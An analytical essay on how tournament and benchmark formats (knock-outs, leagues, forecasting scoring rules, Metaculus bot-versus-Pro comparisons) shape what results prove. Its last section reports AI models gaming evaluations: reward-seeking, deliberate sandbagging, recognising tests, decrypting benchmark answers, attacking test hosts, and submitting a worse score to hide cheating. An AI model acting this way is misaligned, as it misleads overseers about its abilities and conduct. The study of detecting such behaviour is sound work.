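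In an all-play-all league with 40 games for each pair, the best player would finish first at least 96 per cent of the time. The league takes 1,120 games, which is enough for a knock-out with 160 games in each match, and she would win that about 98 per cent of the time. Knock-outs are therefore a poor way to find the best player mainly because their matches are short.

Longer matches don't fix the knock-out format's other weakness, which is that the second-best player can go out before the final. If the stronger player always wins and the draw is random, the second-best of eight players reaches the final only four times in seven, because the other three times she is in the best player's half. Seeding prevents this, but only if the organisers already have a good idea of who the best two are.

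Contestants in a knock-out may also save their effort. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) analysed 4,776 professional matches in darts, where opponents can't interfere with each other's throws. Favourites threw worse when they were likely to face a strong opponent in the next round, and underdogs threw worse the stronger their current opponent was. Both effects make a match result a less direct measure of skill.

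A Swiss tournament pairs players with similar scores in each round, and nobody is eliminated. It finds a leader in few rounds, but players in the middle can reach the same score against opponents of very different strength. Someone who loses in the first round then meets weaker opponents and can catch up with a player who has faced the leaders. A contestant who needs only a place in the top half may benefit from an early draw. Because players keep meeting opponents with similar scores, most finish near 50 per cent, so a middling score is informative only together with the opponents' ratings.

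CodinGame, a site where people write programs to play games, ranks the programs on a rating ladder, which has no final round. A new entry first plays 10 games against opponents from the whole leaderboard and then 100 against programs near its own rank. According to *Multiplayer Contests Ranking System*, the site initially places an entry by its estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty in that estimate, so new entries start lower than they probably deserve. Games against similarly ranked programs establish an entry's rank efficiently, but the entry may never face a program ranked far from it that exploits one of its weaknesses.

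People can also manipulate a ladder by choosing when to play. Board Game Arena's *What is Arena Mode?* gives this as the main reason for replacing the site's old ranking. The best way to become world number one had been to reach a very high rating, sometimes by choosing opponents carefully, and then stop playing. If a rating fluctuates around the player's true level with a standard deviation of 40 points, the highest of 20 separate readings will on average be about 75 points above that level. The new system has seasons in which players can't avoid playing or facing the best opponents.

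### Game Arena's knock-out and league

In August 2025, Google and its data-science site Kaggle ran a public chess knock-out for eight language models from six companies and laboratories, and also ranked the same models in a league. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* called the knock-out a "fun exhibition" and said the final ranking would come from the league.

OpenAI's o3 won the knock-out, beating Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4 by 4–0 each, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. A model needed only 2½ points to advance, so these matches continued after the result was settled. All four quarter-finals ended 4–0, as Pinhata reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*. The four losers therefore can't be ranked by their scores.

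The league answered that question with more than 40 games for each pair. It also provided an estimate of the gap at the top. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 a rating of 1395. By the Elo formula, o3 should score 84 per cent against Grok 4. If none of the games were drawn, o3 would win four in a row about half the time, so the 4–0 final fits the league's estimate, though it would fit any other large gap just as well.

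Neither format shows how well the winner plays in absolute terms unless someone also compares the models with other players. In one game of the final, annotated in The Spectator Australia, o3 lost its queen for a bishop on move 12. Four moves later Grok 4 blundered its own queen, and o3 went on to win. A rating of 1686 is typical of an ordinary club player and far below the 3000 that chess engines need to enter their top championship.

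A league can also keep adding newer models, while a knock-out result stays fixed. By early 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking.

### Relative scores at AtCoder

In July 2025, OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The Japanese site AtCoder had invited a dozen programmers who were among the world's best at optimisation problems, which have no known perfect answer. The programmers had ten hours to write a program that guided robots across a grid in as few moves as possible.

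AtCoder scored the programs relative to each other. On each test case, the program with the lowest cost gets full marks, and every other program gets the lowest cost divided by its own. This stops a few test cases with large costs from dominating the total, but it also makes each entrant's score depend on the rest of the field. In an invented contest with two test cases, a third programmer changes who is ahead:

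| Programmer | Cost, test 1 | Cost, test 2 | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 1.65 | 1.33 |
| B | 150 | 130 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| C | 1,000 | 65 | – | 1.10 |

B leads A until C enters. C finishes last, but its excellent result on the second test makes B's advantage there worth much less. A then wins, although neither A nor B has changed. A contestant can't do much to exploit this, but it means the size of a lead under relative scoring depends on the other entrants as well as on the difference between the two programs.

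Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, won the final with about 9.5 per cent more points than OpenAI's model, which came second. The organisers used a very large number of test cases, so luck in the choice of cases probably had little effect on the ranking. All the cases came from a single problem, though, so the result is strong evidence that Dębiak solved that problem better than the model, but weaker evidence that he would beat it on another.

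The model's second place was in some ways more informative than Dębiak's first. It beat every finalist except Dębiak, and each of them had qualified by beating large fields. A mediocre optimiser could not have done that on an average day. Five months later, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against about 800 people. The agent had entered before, coming 21st in a contest in May, so its win should be discounted for repeated attempts, as a win in a prize challenge would be.

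### A game with no best strategy

In a resource-allocation game, a player's rank depends even more on who else enters. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of one such game, Colonel Blotto. Each player submitted one plan dividing 100 campaign trips among nine states, and every plan played every other plan once. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match.

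No plan beats all others, as three simple ones show:

- **Equal.** About 11 trips to every state.
- **Five strong.** 20 trips to each of the last five states and none to the first four. This beats the equal plan by five states to four.
- **Four strong.** One trip to each of the first four states, 24 to each of the next four and none to the last. This beats the five-strong plan 8–1 but loses to the equal plan 5–4.

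The best plan therefore depends on how many entrants choose each type. The five-strong plan would come first in a field of equal plans but do badly in a field of other five-strong plans.

The first tournament was for people only, and the second added a few plans from language models. The third had 207 plans from people and 207 from models, and people took the top ten places. If the two groups had been equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 1,100 tries. But the averages were close to the even split of 4.5 states per match, with people winning 4.63 and models 4.37.

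The scoring rule helps explain how the top ten could be so one-sided when the averages differed only slightly. A match was worth one point however many states the winner took, so winning five was enough. All ten of the best plans put more than 11 trips into exactly five states. Nearly half of the human plans were of this type, compared with 19 per cent of the model plans. Plans strong in eight states won the most states on average, about 5.5 a match, but none of them reached the top ten.

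The top ten also compares individual people with repeated attempts by 26 models, some of them very small. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 71 per cent of the available points over nine plans. The weakest averaged 16 per cent, and the winning human plan earned 86 per cent. Even if Gemini's plans had been as good and as varied as people's, the best of its nine would usually have scored well below the best of people's 207. The tournament is good evidence that people chose better plans than this mixture of 2025 models did, but not that a typical person would beat the strongest model.

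Prizes went to the ten highest-placed people in each tournament, so contestants had a reason to try something unusual. But they hardly changed their plans between tournaments, even when half of their opponents were models. The plan that won the first two tournaments came fourth in the third. Its steady results against three different sets of opponents are better evidence of its quality than any single placing.

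### Crashes in drone races

The format of a race determines how much a mistake affects the result. Suppose an autonomous drone is always faster than a human pilot but crashes on 10 per cent of its laps, while the human never crashes. If each side's fastest lap out of ten counts, a crash loses the drone only that lap, and it will almost certainly win. If a crash loses the whole race, the drone wins 73 per cent of three-lap races but only 35 per cent of ten-lap races. A pilot who cares only about winning the ten-lap race should therefore fly safely, because the drone will probably crash before the end.

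Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, raced three champion pilots in 2022. The pilots had a week to practise on the course. In time trials, Swift's laps were faster on average and more consistent than the pilots'. In head-to-head races over three laps, it won 15 of 25 and set the fastest time by about half a second.

Eight of Swift's ten defeats involved a collision with a gate or with the other drone, and only two came from being slower. The time trials therefore show its advantage in speed better than the races do, while the races also test whether it can finish the course with an opponent flying nearby. Swift did not know where its opponent was, so it flew as fast as it could even with a safe lead, when a human pilot could slow down, and took no extra risk when it was behind. With the same flying skill, it would probably have won more than 15 races if it had known whether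 it was ahead or behind.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of a professional league in a knock-out tournament in Abu Dhabi. A single crash could have eliminated it, so the format tested reliability as well as speed, though over only a few races.

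## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, entrants estimate the probability of future events, and organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. An entrant can gamble by reporting a more extreme probability than she believes. Whether that helps her depends on how the organisers turn forecasts into scores and scores into prizes.

### Why honesty pays under the quadratic rule

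A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known one is the quadratic rule, which dates from Glenn Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950. If *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a forecast of *y* earns

score = 1 − (y − x)²

A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* therefore has an expected score of

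p × (1 − (1 − y)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − y²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *y* equals *p* and lowers her expected score more the further *y* is from *p*. If she believes the probability is 0.8, her expected score is 0.84 if she reports 0.8, 0.80 if she reports 1 and 0.75 if she reports 0.5. If organisers pay her in proportion to her score, she maximises her expected pay by reporting what she believes.

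### How a single prize rewards exaggeration

Most tournaments give prizes to the highest-ranked entrants, which can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one event and one prize. The first forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she estimates her chance of winning at 0.2. If she reports anything above 0.9 while the second stays honest, she wins if the event happens, and her estimated chance rises to 0.8.

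Under the quadratic rule, exaggerating to 0.91 lowers her expected score only from 0.84 to about 0.83 but quadruples her chance of the prize. The second forecaster can respond with an even higher report. If ties are broken at random and each forecaster knows what the other believes, both end up reporting certainty, and the organiser can no longer tell their forecasts apart.

More questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.8, an honest forecaster says 0.8 each time and an exaggerator says 0.9. The exaggerator scores higher 80 per cent of the time on one question, 38 per cent over ten, 19 per cent over fifty and 8 per cent over a hundred. Against 19 honest rivals who all say 0.8, exaggerating over fifty questions still gives her a 19 per cent chance of first place, compared with 5 per cent if she also said 0.8.

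Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict American college basketball results. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five place.

A small lie can win more often than an extreme one. Suppose three people guess a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest guess wins. If all three honestly say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them instead says slightly less than 0.5, that person wins almost half the time, but saying 0 would win only a quarter of the time.

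### Lotteries that make honesty the best policy

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner deterministically can make an honest report strictly better than any other for every belief. Once the other forecasts are fixed, a report on a single yes-or-no event can lead to only four results: the forecaster always wins, never wins, wins if the event happens, or wins if it doesn't. She can report infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must lead to the same result. If 0.6 and 0.7 lead to the same result, a forecaster who believes 0.6 has the same chance of winning whichever she reports.

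Their solution is to pick the winner by a weighted lottery. The first version, called ELF, works as follows for one event:

1. Each of the *n* entrants starts with an equal chance, 1/*n*.
2. The organiser scores every forecast with a proper scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as the quadratic rule.
3. Each entrant's chance goes up or down by 1/*n* times the difference between her score and the average score of the others.
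4. The organiser draws the winner using these chances.

The entrants' chances of winning always add up to one. An entrant can't influence the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes. Dividing each score by the total would also produce chances that add up to one, but the total depends on the outcome, which would tempt entrants to shade their forecasts towards the less likely result.

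The table returns to the forecaster who believes 0.8 and has an honest rival at 0.9.

| Her report | Chance of prize if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.91 | 50.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% |

Under ELF, exaggeration no longer helps a forecaster, but the prize is awarded almost at random. In a field of ten, no entrant can have more than a 20 per cent chance of winning, even if she is perfect and everyone else is completely wrong. Someone who averages 0.90 while the other nine average 0.80 wins 11 per cent of the time. Adding questions doesn't help, because ELF averages the chances across questions, which is equivalent to holding the lottery on one question picked at random.

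The second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100 per cent as the number of questions grows, but slowly. Suppose one of two forecasters averages 0.02 more than the other on the quadratic rule, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. After a hundred questions, I-ELF picks the better forecaster about 58 per cent of the time, while comparing total scores does so 84 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent, I-ELF needs about 6,800 questions and comparing total scores needs about 270. The figures for total scores assume that both forecasters stay honest without the lottery.

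I-ELF also guarantees honest forecasts only if entrants believe the questions' outcomes are independent. Questions about inflation in successive months would break that condition. Both lotteries need a score with fixed upper and lower limits, which excludes the logarithmic rule because its penalty for a confident wrong answer has no limit.

### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus uses logarithmic scores to compare AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a paid team of its best human forecasters, called Pros. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside developers competed for $50,000. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

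A peer score compares an entrant's logarithmic score with the average of the other entrants' scores. A head-to-head score compares only two sides. On a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots forecast 60 per cent, the Pros forecast 75 per cent and the event happens, the bots score about −22. Subtracting another forecaster's score doesn't change which forecast is best for an entrant who wants to maximise her own average score, so the rule is still proper. In these tournaments, Metaculus scores only the forecast that stands when a question closes.

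Metaculus groups the Pros and the bots into separate teams, and each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. It chooses the ten bots for the bot team by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer. This is a good safeguard because a bot can't earn a place through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season. The figures up to mid-2025 come from a Metaculus review of its own results, and those for summer 2026 from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

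| Season | Bot team's average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6, calculated from the P value |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, and an average of −1.25 means about 1 per cent less. The first four rows don't show a clear trend, because the questions differ from season to season and Wilson and Bash report that Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions only in early 2025. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large for such differences to explain, since the two intervals are far apart and both seasons used all three types of question.

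#### Why the leaderboard adds scores up

Metaculus ranks individual entrants by the sum of their peer scores, because a bot that answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck. In spring 2026, a bot called futuresearch answered 51 of the 297 questions and came 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five.

Ranking by average score would also let an entrant protect an early lead by not answering any more questions. Under ranking by total score, she gains by answering every question on which she expects to beat the average entrant. She still has a reason to skip questions on which she expects to do worse, because a skipped question counts as zero. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, even a bot that joins late starts with zero points, in the middle of the leaderboard.

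### Three headlines from spring 2026

Metaculus titled its spring analysis *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). The results on the same 99 questions could have supported a headline more favorable to the Pros.

| Method | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Count questions | Pros did better on 64% | Professionals win clearly |
| Average the scores | Bots at −1.25, interval includes zero | No clear difference |
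| Rank individuals | Nine of ten Pros ahead of every bot | Professionals sweep the top places |

#### Counting questions

If each side had an even chance on every question, a split as uneven as 64 to 36 would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. By this count, the Pros' lead is statistically significant. The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the Pros won their questions by 10 points on average, for example, the bots must have won theirs by about 14.

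Counting how many questions each forecaster wins also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a hundred events each have a true probability of 0.9, and one forecaster says 0.9 every time while a rival says 0.95. The rival gains 5 points on each of the roughly 90 events that happen and loses 69 on each of the other ten or so. She wins far more questions but is the worse forecaster, by an average of 2 points a question. The spring totals aren't enough to tell whether the Pros were overconfident in this way or the bots had a few very good calls.

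#### Averaging scores

The average rewards honest forecasts, but a few questions can dominate it. In an extreme example published by Metaculus, the question was how highly bots would rank in one of its cups. The Pros saw that two bots were in 277th and 299th place and gave the event a 0.7 per cent chance. The bots failed to find their own ranks and gave it 81 per cent. The event happened, which is worth about 475 points to the bots. That one answer would raise their average over 99 questions by 4.8 points, almost four times the gap in spring 2026.

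The mix of questions also affects the result. The bot team averaged −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on the 21 numeric ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, but a tournament with only yes-or-no questions would probably have shown a wider gap.

A score of −1.25 is equally likely whether the teams are equal or the Pros are truly 2.5 points better, so it doesn't prove a tie. It is evidence against a larger gap, because it is about 6.5 times as likely if the teams are equal as if the Pros are 5 points better.

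#### Ranking individuals

Pros took the top nine places, but many of the score gaps in the ranking were tiny. The leading Pro averaged 25.3 peer points a question, and the ninth averaged 20.57. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, finished tenth with an average of 20.49, 0.08 points behind the ninth Pro.

The claim that nine Pros beat every bot also depends on summing the scores rather than averaging them. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered only 71 of the 99 questions, came 15th. If Metaculus had ranked the top twenty entrants by average score, the bot would have come fifth, ahead of six of the ten Pros. The sum is the safer guide here because the bot's average of 23.16 has an interval from about 11 to 35. But the bot lost most of the places between fifth and 15th by leaving questions unanswered.

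Combining forecasts explains part of the difference between the individual and team results. Against the Pro team, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Bots make different mistakes, and taking the median of their forecasts removes some of them. But adding weak bots eventually makes a team worse. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

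Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous than the individual ranking, because luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place when the list is longer. The summer results support this. According to Wilson, the small change in the bot team's average since spring was well within chance (P = 0.784). But only four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, and Pros held only six of the top ten places, both down from nine. Anyone who followed only the ranking would think the bots had improved a lot in a few months.

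### Bots in open tournaments

Bots have had their most publicised successes in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to anyone. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports that a bot from the London company Mantic came eighth of 549 in summer 2025, the first bot to reach the top ten. Mantic came fourth in the following cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from another company, Preseen, came third in spring 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen.

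A bot then won the summer 2026 cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) calls this the first AI victory in the series. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) names Mantic as the winner, ahead of 676 people. An AI agent writes Eclibra's articles, so it is less certain that Mantic won than that a bot did. The next cup runs until 1 January 2027.

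In its headline, Eclibra calls all 676 people "superforecasters", a term for forecasters with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The cup does not require such a record, and many entrants answer only a few questions. In its review, Metaculus shows how much this matters by comparing its own best-placed bots with the whole field and with the regulars, who answered more than 75 per cent of the questions.

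| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among regulars |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

When scores are added up, a bot can outrank most entrants by automatically answering every question. In summer 2025 the Metaculus bot was in the top 7 per cent of all entrants but the bottom third of the regulars. Everyone who finished above the Metaculus bot was a regular, so Mantic, which came eighth overall, was also eighth among the regulars, who numbered about 51. That is still a good result, but it puts Mantic in the top 16 per cent of regulars, compared with the top 2 per cent of all entrants.

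Luck strongly affects the places near the top. In the spring 2026 tournament with the Pros, Mantic's score had a standard deviation of about 41 points per question. If scores varied as much in a cup of fifty questions, chance alone would typically move a total by about 290 points in either direction. De Neufville shows the summer standings on 20 August, with the bot Laertes first on 661 points and Mantic fifth on 533. The 128-point gap between them is less than half of 290. He compares cup placings to exhibition results.

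Luck is a less likely explanation for Mantic's results over several cups, and Mantic is clearly much better than most of the field. It came eighth and fourth in successive cups and was in fifth place late in the summer 2026 cup, while an ordinary entrant would rarely reach the top ten even once.

Mantic did less well against the Pros in spring 2026. It came fourth of 173 bots over all 297 questions, but 19th on the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, behind all ten Pros. It averaged 12.9 peer points on those questions, compared with 18.6 for the lowest-placed Pro. Part of this is probably bad luck, since the interval for Mantic's average runs from about 5 to 21.

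### What a forecaster adds to the market price

A forecaster can also score well by copying, because proper scoring rules reward accurate probabilities wherever they come from. A high score may therefore reflect information that the organisers supplied. This affects ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, its organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap between the two had probably closed.

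Half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and entrants see the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what someone would score by submitting that probability unchanged. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent earns 50, this approach scores about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi, the best AI system.

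About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the market's number. The benchmark's own baseline models averaged 51.5 without that number and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the market, and they would have scored higher by repeating its number. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none of the 527 entries was demonstrably better than the market, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

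Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is also hard to interpret because the two didn't compete at the same time. The human scores come from 39 people who forecast once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been decided. AI systems have answered up to 3,076 market questions since then. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would let both sides answer the same questions with the same news available.

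## Contestants who aim only to pass, and formats that still measure them

A forecaster who submits the market's probability unchanged breaks no rule and scores well, but she shows only that she can copy a number. What a result proves depends on what the contestant was trying to do. Some contestants want only to pass, some want to fail or at least look weak, and some want to pass by a route the organiser did not intend.

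### What a pass and a fail prove

If a contestant passes by the intended route, and luck and repeated attempts are unlikely explanations, she can do at least what the task requires. A fail sets an upper limit on her ability only if she wanted to pass and tried her best.

Suppose able contestants who try their best pass a test 90 per cent of the time and unable ones 5 per cent. The table shows what happens if half of each group fails on purpose, or if half of each group uses a shortcut that always works.

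| Behaviour | Able contestants pass | Unable contestants pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of "able" | Likelihood ratio of a fail, in favour of "unable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries | 90% | 5% | 18 | 9.5 |
| Half fail on purpose | 45% | 2.5% | 18 | 1.8 |
| Half use the shortcut | 95% | 52.5% | 1.8 | 9.5 |

Deliberate failure leaves a pass as convincing as before, because nobody passes while trying to fail, but it makes a fail nearly worthless as evidence. A shortcut has the opposite effect. In practice, contestants who can't pass have no need to fail on purpose, and if only the able ones do, the ratio for a pass falls from 18 to 9.

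A contestant who wants only to pass belongs in the first row, because she tries as hard as passing requires. Her result is a fair guide to whether she can reach the pass mark, but a misleading measure of how far her ability exceeds it.

### Stopping at the mark

Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2008 Olympics in 9.69 seconds, although he slowed down and spread his arms before the line. The gold medal went to whoever finished first, regardless of time. A year later he ran 9.58 seconds. He may have improved in between, but he clearly could have run faster than 9.69 that day in 2008.

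Training can affect a language model much as the prospect of a medal affects a human contestant. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to spot because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves exactly like a model that follows their wishes.

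Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Neither version had safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they suggest that the kind of training done between the two versions can make a model more sensitive to the pass criterion.

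A model that will do almost anything to satisfy the grader is unlikely to fail a capability test for lack of trying, so its failures are informative. Its passes are a problem in tests of honesty or caution, because those tests are meant to show how the model behaves when nobody is grading it.

### Failing on purpose

At the 2012 Olympics, four badminton pairs tried to lose their last group matches because they expected a defeat to give them an easier opponent in the knock-out rounds. At least one pair in each match had already qualified. Officials disqualified all four pairs for not using their best efforts. This case seems to count against the law firm CMS's claim, in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), that strategic underperformance is not typical of human behaviour.

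Handicaps create a more lasting temptation to play badly on purpose. Golfers call a player a sandbagger if she keeps her handicap high by playing badly when little is at stake. Similarly, a player in Jerusalem could have earned a larger head start by losing in the first round. Golf's World Handicap System limits the benefit of sandbagging by using only the best eight of a player's last 20 rounds.

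Suppose a golfer's scores over 20 rounds vary with a standard deviation of three strokes, and she deliberately adds ten strokes to five of those rounds. Her average over all 20 would rise by 2.5 strokes, but the average of her best eight would rise by only about two thirds of a stroke, because the spoiled rounds drop out. An organiser who suspects sandbagging should likewise give more weight to a contestant's best results, although the best of many results also contains more luck.

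#### Evidence from language models

Language models can also underperform selectively. According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), earlier research showed this by leading models to believe that high scores would have bad consequences for them, such as shutdown. But whether they underperform depends on the task. When asked to write code, models sometimes stated in their reasoning that they intended to do badly, then produced correct code.

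In all these cases, researchers had given the model a reason to do badly. CMS reports that, by late 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found no evidence of models sandbagging spontaneously.

Højmark and colleagues cite a later case, Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the right answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model chose its score for the impression it would make, but it did so to hide cheating, so this is not a clear case of hiding ability.

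#### Fails that prove ability

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below a capability that the tester may not know. The paper therefore compares a model's scores on data-analysis questions with and without a notice that a high score will lead its developers to remove the ability being tested. A large difference between the two scores is evidence of sandbagging even if nobody knows the model's true limit.

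Psychologists use another method to assess people who claim memory loss or brain damage, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to language models. On a test with two possible answers to each question, someone who knows nothing should get about half of them right. On 100 questions, guessing gives 35 or fewer right answers only about once in 570 tries. A person who scores 35 therefore probably knew many of the right answers and avoided them.

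The method only catches sandbaggers who avoid the right answers often enough to score far below chance. A sandbagger who ignores the questions and guesses will score about 50 and look ignorant. Something similar happened in *Below-Chance Blindness*, where small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, that produces a score near chance. A score far below chance is therefore strong evidence of sandbagging, but a score near chance does not rule it out. There is no standard detection method yet, and in December 2025 AISI published an exercise that evaluated ten candidates.

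### Knowing that it is a test

A contestant who wants to behave differently in tests has to recognise them. People in a contest always know they are in one, and AI models increasingly do too. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's summary of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

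A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. In its audit, Anthropic used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, an observer can't tell whether to adjust the model's scores up or down.

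The adjustment could be upward or downward. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and naming the right objective moved scores substantially in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one. The models that most often guessed the objective wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

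A small experiment with a newer model at first seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut and added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent.

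That result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line mentions behaviour and so hints at what the test measures. If so, organisers should state the pass criterion clearly when testing capability, so that nobody fails by misunderstanding it. In a test of whether a model behaves well unprompted, stating the criterion would tell the model how to behave.

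### Passing by another route

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described a model passing a test in a way nobody had planned. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. That requires considerable skill, but it doesn't show how well the model can search the web.

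Attempts to cheat are common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules define which systems the model may attack. Every model AISI analysed tried to break the rules in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer running the test. Cheating did not become consistently more or less frequent as models became more capable.

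In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so no model could solve it. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. An impossible task is a useful check because anyone who passes it must have cheated. Organisers could include a few on purpose if the test is secure enough.

The usual remedy is to check how the contestant passed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Asking the models is much less reliable, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reviewers also learn less from a model's written reasoning when the model can do more without it. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared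 with about six minutes for the previous best.

A human contestant can also get round the test, for example by secretly consulting an engine in an online chess challenge. In other cases, whether the contestant has got round the test depends on what the organiser wants to know. Kellin Pelrine followed the rules of Go when he beat KataGo with the ring attack. His wins were good evidence that KataGo had a serious weakness, but not that he was the better player.

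### The Turing test

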